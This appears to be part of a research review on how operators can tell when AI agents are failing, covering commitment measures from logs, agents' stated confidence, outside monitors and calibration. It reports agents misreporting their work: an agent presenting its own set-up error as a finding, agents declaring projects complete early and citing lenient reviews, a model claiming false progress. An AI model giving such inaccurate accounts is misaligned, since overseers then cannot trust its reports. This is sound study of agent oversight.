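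Mehta and Datta also report that similarity was about the same for correct questions and "confidently wrong" ones, where the agent kept giving the same wrong answer. This supports their view that the measure covers only stability, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because it seems to depend on a strict scoring rule. That rule required the exact reference wording, which put accuracy at 70% and counted 21 questions as confidently wrong. A later experiment on 100 questions also accepted answers that shared enough words with the reference. The standard agent then scored 92%, and only four questions were consistently wrong. The agent may therefore have answered many of the 21 correctly in different words, which could explain why similarity was about the same. Four questions are too few to show whether similarity differs for real errors.

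That later experiment tested whether pushing an agent to commit helps. Mehta and Datta made three copies of each run after step 3. One continued unchanged, one received an instruction to choose a reasoning strategy and not change it, and one received a neutral message of about the same length as that instruction.

| Condition | Similarity at step 4 | Variability of step count | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
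| Standard agent | 0.922 | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Neutral message | 0.979 | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.995 | 0.095 | 90.8% |

The instruction cut variability by 28% compared with the neutral message, partly because variability was higher with the neutral message than with the standard agent. Compared with the standard agent, the reduction was 15%, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Accuracy did not improve. The agent still got all four of the consistently wrong questions wrong, and accuracy tended to fall slightly on the questions where variability fell most. The neutral message also raised similarity without making behaviour more stable, which is further evidence that shared text alone can raise the similarity measure.

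Mehta and Datta also never observed an agent passing over evidence that would have changed its course, so their experiments can't show that any settled run was premature. They suggest running more samples or searches on questions whose runs still disagree, and having a separate checker review converged runs before accepting them. They advise against using the instruction to commit as a general fix, since it can entrench a wrong interpretation.

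### Reading commitment from a log

Most commercial models don't expose their hidden states, and few operators want to pay for ten runs of every task. The log of a single run is nearly always available, and it offers several simple measures. Consider an invented ten-step repair:

1. The agent reads the bug report and writes that the date parser is at fault.
2. It searches for the parser.
3. It opens the parser's file.
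4. It opens the parser's tests.
5. It edits the parser.
6. It runs the tests, and one fails.
7. It opens the calendar module.
8. It undoes the first edit and changes the calendar module instead.
9. It runs the tests, and they pass.
10. It submits the patch.

| Measure | Value | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Steps before the first stated conclusion | 0 | The agent later abandoned that conclusion |
| Steps before the first edit | 4 | The edit may be only an experiment |
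| Files read before the first edit | 2 | The count ignores whether they were the relevant files |
| Step of the last change to the patch | 8 | Nobody knows it until the run ends |

Only the last measure matches the definition of a commitment point. The other three can be taken while the agent is still working, but in this run they would have flagged an agent that later corrected itself. For a research agent, the equivalent measure is the number of searches before the first stated conclusion.

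*Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) defines an edit or a submission as premature if the agent makes it before examining the relevant evidence. Its proposed check, ECLoop, blocks such an action until the required evidence appears in the log. For example, the agent may have to inspect the code that calls a function before editing that function. This definition is closer to the meaning of "premature" than a step count is, but it depends on a good specification of the evidence each action requires.

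### Whether early editing predicts failure

The evidence is limited for single runs and stronger for comparisons between agents. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It classified every step by both the action and its result, so a clean edit and one that caused a syntax error counted as different events. Agents that gathered context before editing and put more effort into testing succeeded more often.

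One of their examples is a one-line repair in Django, a web framework. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit, tested it several times and solved the task in 37 actions. An agent using GPT-4 in the same agent framework took 36 actions and failed. It found the right file but produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests. The number of actions would not have distinguished the successful run from the failed one.

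However, Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that these habits vary by agent and change little with the task. Reading few files before the first edit may therefore mostly be a sign of a weaker agent. Their strongest figure, a rank correlation of −0.78 between patching in the first ten steps and success, also appears to compare agents with one another. It could help an operator choose an agent, but it is little help in deciding which of that agent's outputs to reject.

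Whether failed runs are longer than successful ones depends on which runs are compared. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which failed runs were consistently longer. Mehtiyev and Assunção found the same when they compared each agent's successes and failures across different tasks, but harder tasks also take longer. When they compared different agents on the same task, the failed runs were shorter. That comparison controls for difficulty, but the agents may differ in ability. Each agent tried each task only once, so the data can't show whether longer runs do better when one agent repeats the same task.

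*SkillFlow* (2026) compares four runs of a single task. In the two failed runs, the agent kept searching and viewing files but never made a successful edit, while the two successful runs each included at least two important edits. A rule that flagged early editing would have missed both failures. Four runs can't establish a general pattern, but they show that an agent can fail by never committing to a course.

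*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) reports that, for most models, opening more files past a certain point is a sign of struggle. The study also looked at 63 tasks that SWE-agent failed and a simpler system, Agentless, solved. SWE-agent was more than twice as likely to make five or more edits in a row when it failed as when it succeeded. Repeated editing may therefore be a more useful warning than early editing, although hard tasks probably also cause more repeated editing.

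*IDE-Bench* (2026) counts "premature editing" directly. It occurred together with thrashing (repeated changes that don't converge) in 584 failed runs, or 18.4% of the failures. This is consistent with early action leading to unstable editing, but the count covers only failed runs, and the label has no predictive value if successful agents edit just as early.

The codebase also affects these measures. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared agents on cleaner and messier versions of the same code. In one repository, the number of messages before the first edit changed by 19%, while the pass rate changed by only 1.3 percentage points. A threshold set on one project could therefore be wrong for another. Across 143,209 runs, *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) found that agents with nearly equal success rates had reproducibly different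 workflows.

Many failures also happen after the agent has found the right place in the code. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) sorted failed runs by the stage at which they went wrong and found that, in two widely used frameworks, capable models failed mostly because their edits were poor. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 tasks that needed only small patches but none of the 19 agents solved. The best agent found the correct file in all 12 and edited it in ten.

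In one of these, the plotting library Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution on high-density screens and then saves the doubled value. Each time a user saves and reloads the figure, the resolution doubles again. The fix is three lines long, but it requires knowing that the library stores the original value elsewhere. An alarm based on how many files an agent had read could easily miss such a failure.

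### First attempts in research tasks

The coding studies include many older models, but a related habit appears in current ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks drawn from work at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. In results published in November, no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

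In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking a model to compare its draft with an alternative may not lead it to revise. Hong's results don't establish that relying on a first attempt predicts failure, because no output fully met the standard and could serve as a comparison.

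An earlier round of the project, published in October, included a mistake that a second look could have caught. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the token budget too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. It had settled on an explanation without checking its own set-up, even though the missing answers should have prompted it to check.

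On longer projects, agents have stopped with time and money left. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test built around two unpublished AI papers to see how agents handle work that requires testing ideas and backtracking. Human experts rejected the agents' work. R&D World reports that each agent had a budget of $3,000, but the runs ended at $1,130 and $1,235. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline.

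Over ten rounds of revision on one paper, the agent's own review never recommended acceptance and mostly returned "weak reject". The agents gave too much weight to their most lenient review tool and cited it in their final reports. An unused budget and a string of negative reviews are both easy to find in a log. But there were only two projects and both were rejected, so there is no way to tell whether either sign would separate good work from bad.

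## Asking an agent how likely it is to succeed, before, during and after the work

An operator can also ask the agent for its probability of success, which requires neither repeated runs nor access to the model's internal states. How useful the answer is depends on when the operator asks, what the agent has seen by then, and the exact question.

### What the agent sees and what it is asked

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of success at all three stages. Before the work, they showed models a short programming task, told them not to solve it, and asked for a percentage. For the later estimates, they used software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agent gave a new estimate after every tool call and another after submitting. It had access to its earlier reasoning, the output of its commands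 and the number of tool calls it had left out of 70.

Kaddour and colleagues had separate agents estimate how likely the repair was to succeed. Each ran on the same model as the agent that did the repair, but started fresh and could only read files.

| Stage | What the estimating agent saw |
|---|---|
| Before | The task description and the original code |
| During | The run so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps |
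| After | The task description and the code with the finished patch applied |

The agent that judged the finished patch did not see how the other agent had produced it, and none of the agents estimating success saw test results.

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had the working agent score each tool call from 0 to 100. Under their main prompt, the agent rated how likely that step was to bring in useful information. This differs from how likely the run is to succeed, since a run can fail even if it includes a good search.

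A model can also judge more accurately when it gives its reason before its verdict. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had 12 models judge whether small hardware designs met their specifications. Putting the reason first raised accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points on three models that gave short answers, but made little difference to models that already reasoned at length. Telling the three models to trace the logic step by step, while still giving the verdict first, did not help. In one reply, Gemma 4 labelled a circuit correct, worked through it, and then wrote that it was buggy. The experiment tested verdicts rather than percentages, but a model that must estimate its chance of success before any reasoning probably has the same problem.

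### Advance estimates with money at stake

Barkan and colleagues asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark before attempting it. Every model overestimated how often it would succeed, although most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. Overconfidence fell steadily from the weaker Claude models to the stronger ones. The GPT and Llama models showed no such trend, so a more capable model does not necessarily give better estimates.

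The researchers then offered each model a series of nine paid contracts. A correct program earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and the model could decline. If p is the chance of success, accepting a contract has an expected profit of:

p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = (2p − 1) dollars

To maximize average profit, a model should therefore accept whenever p is above 50%. The model could solve the tasks in half the contracts and failed those in the other half, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, the same as declining them all. Perfect choices would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

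After each contract it accepted, the model received feedback on whether its program had worked. Its instructions were to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profit had risen. GPT-4.1 kept accepting about as many as before and roughly broke even.

Barkan and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more by becoming more selective, although it got no better at recognising which tasks it would fail. As with the inflated forecast in the first section, a higher cut-off makes up for estimates that are consistently too high, provided they rank the tasks well. An operator can also raise the cut-off from outside.

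The models' decisions mostly fitted their stated estimates, in that each model accepted contracts above some threshold and declined those below it. Barkan and colleagues used these thresholds to work out how much each model disliked losses. Let u(w) be the value a model places on having earned w dollars so far. At the threshold probability t, accepting and declining are worth the same:

t × u(w + 1) + (1 − t) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

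We can set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 for a model that has earned nothing yet. A threshold of 75% then gives u(−1) = −3, so losing a dollar would count three times as much as gaining one. Every model was risk-averse by this method.

A model that states a 70% chance of success and then declines the task may be loss-averse, or its decision may already allow for its stated percentages being too high. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations. If the second is right, the refusal is better evidence of the model's chance of success than the percentage is.

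The contracts were also easier to judge than ordinary work. Barkan and colleagues chose tasks that either all the models solved or all of them failed, with small adjustments for two models released later, so the set had few tasks of medium difficulty. They also switched off extended reasoning, because a reasoning model could have solved the whole task before giving its "advance" estimate.

### Estimates before and after a software repair

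Kaddour and colleagues used harder tasks, a sample of 100 from SWE-bench Pro, whose software changes average 107 lines across about four files. The next part explains the third kind of estimate in the table, which comes from a reviewer told to look for bugs.

| Model | Actual success | Mean estimate: before / after / bug-finding | AUROC: before / after / bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% / 73% / 61% | 0.62 / 0.58 / 0.55 |
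| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% / 77% / 62% | 0.53 / 0.51 / 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% / 61% / 47% | 0.64 / 0.55 / 0.64 |

After the work, the agents predicted success at 2 to 3.5 times the real rate. Recalibration can correct this overestimate, as it did for GPT-5.2-Codex in the first section. The low AUROC of 0.51 to 0.58 is the bigger problem, because it means the estimates were almost no help in telling good patches from bad ones.

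All three models' estimates were slightly better before the work than after it, even though the models had less information then. The difference may be due to chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before and 0.46 to 0.70 after, and Claude's intervals were just as wide. All three models worked on the same 100 tasks, so their matching results are not three independent tests. Gemini's advance estimates averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rank some tasks as more likely to succeed than others.

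Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. One task involved a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the agent gave a 45% chance of success and named the main risk as finding the exact internal name that the underlying browser engine uses. The agent that saw the finished patch gave it an 82% chance because the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed.

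Most errors were overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

Favouring their own model's work can't be the main cause of reviewers' overconfidence. In a small test with 25 patches, the reviewers were overconfident whichever model wrote the patches. GPT-5.2-Codex rated patches from its own model 23 percentage points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

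### Asking for bugs instead of approval

The standard prompt asked the reviewer to estimate how likely the patch was to be correct. The bug-finding prompt told it to look for problems, such as unhandled edge cases, and report them before giving an estimate. The bug-finding review was more thorough and cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for the standard review.

The bug-finding reviewer sometimes caught problems that the standard reviewer had missed. One patch to OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, added an identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches. The standard reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later function left the new field out of the output, so users would never see it. It gave the patch 25%, and the patch failed. But this kind of review is not dependable. For the repair in the first section whose estimate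 rose from 72% to 92%, the bug-finding reviewer still gave 85%, and that patch failed too.

Average confidence fell for all three models, which improved calibration, but almost anything that lowers confidence does that when agents are this overconfident. The prompt helps an operator choose between patches only if it lowers confidence more on bad patches than on good ones.

Here is an invented example with one good patch and one bad one:

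| | Good patch | Bad patch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard review | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| After a uniform drop | 68% | 63% | 5 points |
| After a drop that adds information | 75% | 57% | 18 points |

Kaddour and colleagues ran this check on the real patches. They subtracted each patch's bug-finding estimate from its standard estimate, then averaged the differences separately for patches that passed and patches that failed.

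| Model | Drop on patches that passed | Drop on patches that failed | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

GPT-5.2-Codex just lowered its confidence in everything. The prompt left its ECE at 0.30, far worse than Platt scaling achieves without a second review. The other two models may have gained real information, since their AUROC also rose, but neither increase is statistically significant. Equal average drops can also hide changes in how individual patches rank, so it makes sense to check AUROC as well as the averages.

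Stricter prompts can also make a model reject more correct work. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked models whether short programs met their requirements. With a plain yes-or-no prompt on one benchmark, GPT-4o accepted 4 buggy programs and rejected 43 correct ones. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix for any fault, it accepted no buggy programs but rejected 120 correct ones, 77 more than before.

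These reviewers were too harsh from the start, whereas those in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment were too lenient. Mahmud's reviewers were also harsh, and across the 12 models they rejected correct designs 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. The studies used different models, and short programs and single hardware modules differ a lot from repairs that span several files. Before adopting a bug-finding prompt, an operator should check whether the reviewer is too harsh or too lenient on the work it will review.

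### Estimates while the work is under way

Kaddour and colleagues found that agents' estimates of their chance of success fell during the run whether or not they were heading for failure. A useful estimate would fall when the agent is heading for failure and hold steady otherwise.

| Model | Mean estimate at 25% / 50% / 75% of the run | AUROC at the same points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% / 63% / 47% | 0.53 / 0.51 / 0.53 |
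| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% / 80% / 67% | 0.49 / 0.64 / 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% / 37% / 17% | 0.62 / 0.52 / 0.52 |

Confidence declined in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. The average estimates for successful and failed runs stayed within 5 points of each other throughout. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points on successful runs and 38 on failed ones, so stopping the runs with the steepest declines would have tended to stop successful ones. Gemini's AUROC improved by the midpoint, but with only 22 successes, that could be chance.

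GPT's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first and last of these points because its average estimate moved closer to the true success rate. But its estimates were no better at separating the runs that succeeded from those that failed.

Claude Opus 4.5 estimated an average 17% chance of success when it read three-quarters of a run and 61% when it saw only the finished patch. The work had progressed in between, but a jump that large suggests the estimate depends heavily on what the agent is shown. An unfinished run is full of errors and dead ends that don't appear in a finished patch, and the prompt specifically asked about signs of confusion.

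In the experiment by Barkan and colleagues, the Claude Sonnet models grew more confident during the work when they estimated their own chances of success. Their confidence at first rose faster in the runs that would succeed, which improved AUROC. It then caught up in the runs that would fail, and AUROC fell below its starting level. For several of the models, AUROC rose again when they were asked to reflect after submitting. For most of the OpenAI models, AUROC improved during the run.

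Only four of the ten models were significantly better at ranking their successes above their failures after submitting than at the first step: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off. Reasoning models did no better than the others. GPT-4o, which was the worst at the repairs, was the only model that became substantially less overconfident as it worked.

Agents can give bad estimates because they misjudge what their own actions have done. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran eight recent models on 100 simulated household tasks and occasionally made an action fail. In one run, the simulator made the agent drop a piece of bread. The model concluded from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread and reported progress with 88% confidence, although the bread was visible on the floor. After such false reports, all eight models became more confident, on average,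 in their forecasts of the final result. The increase was smaller than after real progress, so the forecasts were still somewhat informative.

### Research tasks, where the last estimate works

Li and colleagues found a much stronger signal on web research, but only at the very end. They tested five open-weight models with between 27 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The questions came from BrowseComp and its Chinese-language counterpart, which ask for facts that take long searches to find, and from Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of expert-level academic questions. The agents could make up to 80 calls to search the web and read pages. Each model tried 646 questions eight times, for about 5,000 runs per model.

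At the last step, stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85, ranging from 0.74 to 0.92 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. It did better than measures based on token probabilities. Li and colleagues also compared it with agreement among all eight attempts in two models. Stated confidence did better on both BrowseComp sets, using an eighth of the compute, but agreement did better on Humanity's Last Exam.

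*BrowseConf* (2025) found a similar pattern in other models on BrowseComp. Answers given with less than 70% confidence were almost never right, while those above 95% were right more than twice as often as average. The models' stated confidence was still far too high, since even the most accurate model in the 90–94% band was right only 53% of the time.

In Li and colleagues' study, no measure had a mean AUROC above 0.60 halfway through the run, and all were still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete. Classifiers that combined several measures did no better than stated confidence alone.

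The difference matters a lot in practice. Suppose an operator flags every run with confidence below 90%:

| When the operator checks | Flagged runs that fail | Failures that get flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 64% | 96% |
| At the end | 88% | 76% |

Since 62% of all runs failed, the halfway flag is hardly better than flagging runs at random. The flag at the end is useful for, say, deciding which runs to restart, but it misses the 24% of failures that finish with at least 90% confidence. If these averages held for a single batch, about a third of the runs that pass the check would still be wrong.

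### Path switching

Li and colleagues explain the weak early signal by path switching, in which an agent drops its current line of search and tries another. In one BrowseComp run, the agent had to identify a headmaster of the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s. The answer was Francis L. Bartels.

| Step | Action | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for a headmaster who became an ambassador | 70% |
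| 2 | Rewords the search | 65% |
| 3 | Switches to a headmaster whose student won a Nobel Prize | 60% |
| 4 | Switches again, combining the school, the laureate and the ambassador | 55% |
| 5 | Opens the Wikipedia page on Bartels | 85% |
| 6 | Searches for Nobel laureates among the school's former students | 90% |
| 7 | Confirms the answer | 95% |

The lowest score came on the search that led to the answer. A rule that stopped runs below 60% would have ended this one just before it succeeded. The first two scores were for a line of search the agent soon abandoned, so they had little to do with the result.

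Li and colleagues counted switches by searching the runs for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". In a check against 200 hand-labelled runs, almost everything this method flagged was a real switch, but it missed about a quarter of the real switches. It found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, 70% of runs on the Chinese version and 37% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam. On BrowseComp, it found an average of 8.5 switches per run.

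They then compared confidence before and after the last switch in each run. In the five steps before it, the correlation between confidence and correctness stayed between -0.15 and 0.15. Five steps after it, the correlation had reached 0.3 to 0.5. Hard questions could cause both more switching and poorer early estimates, so the researchers repeated the test on GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs with the questions grouped by how often the model solved them.

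| Questions | AUROC one step before the last switch | AUROC five steps after it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (0–2 successes in 8) | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Medium (3–5) | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Easy (6–8) | 0.57 | 0.77 |

The increase appears in every group, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it. But the steps after the last switch come later in the run, when the agent has read more and may already have found the answer. Confidence could improve for that reason even if switching had no effect. Early estimates were also weak on Humanity's Last Exam, where most runs had no detected switch. A better test would compare runs that had recently switched with runs that had not, at the same distance from the end. A monitor could not use the last switch as a cue anyway, because nobody knows which switch is last until the run ends.

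The wording of the question may also contribute, because a low score for a search can be accurate even when the run later succeeds by another route. Li and colleagues tried two other prompts on one model, including one that put the question in a separate call, and found the same weak start and sharp rise at the end. But both prompts asked about success if the agent continued on its current path, so the results don't show whether asking about the whole run, including any later change of direction, would give better early estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains an agent to report its confidence at each step, using eventual success as the target.

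An outside monitor did somewhat better than the agent's own confidence in the middle of a run, but worse at the end. Li and colleagues had a newer model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs and look for patterns such as repeated failed searches. The monitor's AUROC was 0.68 at the midpoint and 0.81 at the end, compared with 0.56 and 0.93 for the agent's own confidence.

### Why the two studies differ

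Last-step confidence was a good guide in one study and almost useless in the other. The studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Kaddour and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Software repairs across several files | Web research and expert questions |
| Who gives the final estimate | A fresh agent on the same model | The agent that did the work |
| What it has seen | The task, the code and the patch | Its own run |
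| Models | Three commercial models | Five open-weight models |
| Tasks | 100, tried once per model | 646, tried eight times per model |
| AUROC at the end | 0.51–0.58 | 0.74–0.92 |

Sample size can't explain the gap, because even the upper ends of the intervals that Kaddour and colleagues report, 0.70 for GPT and 0.67 for Claude, are below the worst result in the other study. But the small sample makes it hard to tell whether the two models' estimates were informative at all.

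The type of work is at most part of the explanation. Li and colleagues also tested three of their models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with the working agent estimating its own chance of success. The final AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.87, so confidence at the last step can help separate successes from failures when agents write and run code. At the midpoint it was 0.66 to 0.78, higher than on web research. The researchers suggest that edits to files make it harder to change direction, and agents did switch less often on these tasks. But command-line tasks differ from multi-file repairs, where hidden tests may check behaviour that the agent never considered, and no study here ran the same models and prompts on both.

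Which agent gives the estimate, and what information it has, may matter more. The agent that did the work has information about which commands failed and which parts it never checked, while a fresh reviewer has only the result. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a separate supervising agent also gave weak estimates. Its predictions of how often a repeat analysis would reach a more positive conclusion had a correlation of only 0.34 with the actual rate, though that experiment measured the stability of conclusions rather than their correctness. Access to the run is not enough by itself, because the agents that read partial runs for Kaddour and colleagues did poorly. Neither study ran the direct test, which would have the working agent and a fresh reviewer rate the same finished repairs, with and without the full record of the run.

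The effect of the choice of model is also untested, because the two studies had no models in common. Newer models from the same three companies gave informative estimates on the household tasks studied by Yang and colleagues. Their eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.87 before the work and 0.69 to 0.86 after it. These figures are not directly comparable with those from the two studies, because each model first listed the requirements it expected to meet and then gave the probability that the list was exactly right. A model that correctly predicted its own failure with high confidence therefore scored well.

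The two kinds of work may also produce different kinds of failure. When a research agent fails, it has often found no answer at all, so it can give a low final score without detecting a subtle error. A failed repair usually still produces a complete patch that looks reasonable. If many of the research failures were obvious, they would raise the AUROC even if the agents were no better at spotting a convincing wrong answer. Researchers could test this by recalculating the AUROC using only the runs in which the agent reported finding the answer.

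## Separating hard tasks from bad attempts

A signal that only identifies hard tasks can't help an operator choose between two attempts at the same task. To find out whether an agent's confidence only identifies hard tasks, we need to know how it changes as tasks get harder. Psychologists have studied this in people for decades.

### The hard–easy effect

In 1977, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people were overconfident on hard sets of general-knowledge questions and underconfident on easy ones. The shift from overconfidence to underconfidence came at sets where people got about 75–80% of the answers right. Psychologists call this pattern the hard–easy effect.

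Knowing about the effect doesn't remove it. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, gave 500 two-choice questions to 35 people, including eight who knew the research on overconfidence. They measured how far each person's confidence responded to difficulty:

Sensitivity = (mean confidence on easy questions − mean confidence on hard ones) / (accuracy on easy questions − accuracy on hard ones)

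A value of 1 means that confidence changes as much as accuracy does, and 0 means that confidence doesn't change at all. Untrained people averaged 0.37 and the experts 0.60. The experts had also overcorrected, since their mean confidence was 68% but they were right 75% of the time.

Language models show the same pattern. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, which stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. The models tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from the law school admission test, where they scored 58.6% on average, and underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well.

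Those question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built a test, LifeEval, that varies only difficulty. The model receives a person's sex and current age and guesses their age at death. It then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability for any guess.

When the guess had to be within one year, the models' mean confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. By the formula above, the sensitivity is 46.3/82.4 = 0.56, close to that of the human experts.

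The models differed greatly, which the average does not show. For each one, Michael and colleagues calculated how steeply overconfidence rose with difficulty. This slope is near 0 if confidence followed difficulty closely and near 1 if it hardly responded. The five reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the six chat models 0.73. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence was much the same however hard the question was. Newer models have replaced all 11, and the low slopes of the reasoning models suggest that the effect may be weaker in their successors.

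### An agent that always states 70%

Overconfidence on hard tasks need not reflect anything specific to hard tasks. An agent that gives every task a 70% chance of success produces this table:

| True success rate | Stated confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | +40 points |
| 50% | 70% | +20 points |
| 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 90% | 70% | −20 points |

This agent's confidence contains no information about any task, so someone who tested it only on hard tasks might wrongly conclude that difficulty makes it overconfident.

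Some recent models come close to this. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to identify a teenager's writing. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88 out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 5.2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were more confident when wrong than when right. Stated confidence predicted which model had answered much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Mixing runs from several models can therefore mislead in the same way as mixing tasks. If the more confident model is also the better one, confidence will seem to identify good runs.

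Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, showed in 2009 that almost any judge will display the effect. Let d be the share of correct answers on a test and f the mean confidence, so that overconfidence is f − d. The effect is a negative covariance between d and f − d across tests:

cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d)

For the agent that always states 70%, f never changes, so the first term is zero and the result is −var(d), which is negative whenever scores differ between tests. More generally, the effect appears whenever sd(f) × corr(d, f) < sd(d), where sd is the standard deviation and corr the correlation. A judge avoids the effect only if its confidence rises at least as steeply as accuracy.

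Even an agent that states its exact chance of success on every task will usually look overconfident when it scores low and underconfident when it scores high, because luck affects the score. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of solving each task and states 70%. It will look 20 points overconfident if it solves five of ten tasks, and 20 points underconfident if it solves nine.

Finding the effect therefore doesn't show whether a judge knows nothing or gives exactly the right probabilities. Its size can still help tell them apart, because luck averages out over large batches, so the effect shrinks towards zero for the perfect judge but stays just as large for the constant agent. Merkle also warns that two tests are too few to establish the effect, so comparing an agent's overconfidence on one hard and one easy benchmark gives only weak evidence about how it responds to difficulty.

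### Noise in confidence, and the replies

A second argument, made by Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, is that random error in the stated number can make sound judgments look biased in either direction. This happens partly because a probability can't go below 0% or above 100%. If an agent's true chance of success is 95% and its statements are off by 10 points either way, it will state 85% or 100%. The average is 92.5%, which looks underconfident. At a true chance of 5%, the same error gives 0% or 15%, and the average of 7.5% looks overconfident.

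Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, tried to remove these artefacts from real data. In 17 of their own sets of results, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. After they corrected for the ends of the scale and for luck in the scores, the fall was 2.0 points. They describe the effect as nearly eliminated, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 4.7 points to a rise of 0.7, so a substantial effect could remain.

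They also found that the choice of questions affects how overconfident people appear. Their review compared 95 sets of questions that researchers had selected with 35 sets drawn at random from a defined population, such as all countries. Mean confidence was 73% for both kinds, but accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones, which suggests that researchers had picked too many trick questions. A benchmark of tasks that earlier agents failed could make later agents look overconfident for the same reason.

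Critics replied that the random questions were easier, so the hard–easy effect would hide any overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues then compared selected and random sets with equal accuracy. At about 65% correct, people were overconfident by 10 points on the selected questions and still by 5 points on the random ones, so difficulty doesn't explain the whole gap.

Experiments that fix difficulty in advance provide a stronger reply. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked questions such as which of two cities had more people. They classed a question as easy if the larger number was much bigger than the smaller, so luck in the answers could not affect the sorting. Accuracy was 81.4% on the easy half and 57.8% on the hard half, and the effect was still strong. They noted that the effect could still be a regression effect, which would arise if their measure of ease were more closely related to accuracy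 than to confidence.

LifeEval also removes luck from the score, because it compares confidence with a calculated probability instead of a few right and wrong answers. Error at the ends of the scale could still contribute, but it would have to be very large to turn 9.6% into 34.2%. The older chat models probably did fail to adjust their confidence to difficulty. This doesn't show whether their confidence could distinguish good answers from bad ones at the same difficulty.

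### Measuring difficulty independently

To compare runs of equal difficulty, an operator needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the agent's confidence. Every available measure has a serious weakness.

| Measure | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate over repeated runs | Reflects difficulty for this particular agent | Needs many runs and a reliable way to grade them |
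| Time a skilled person needs | Available before the agent starts | People and models find different things hard |
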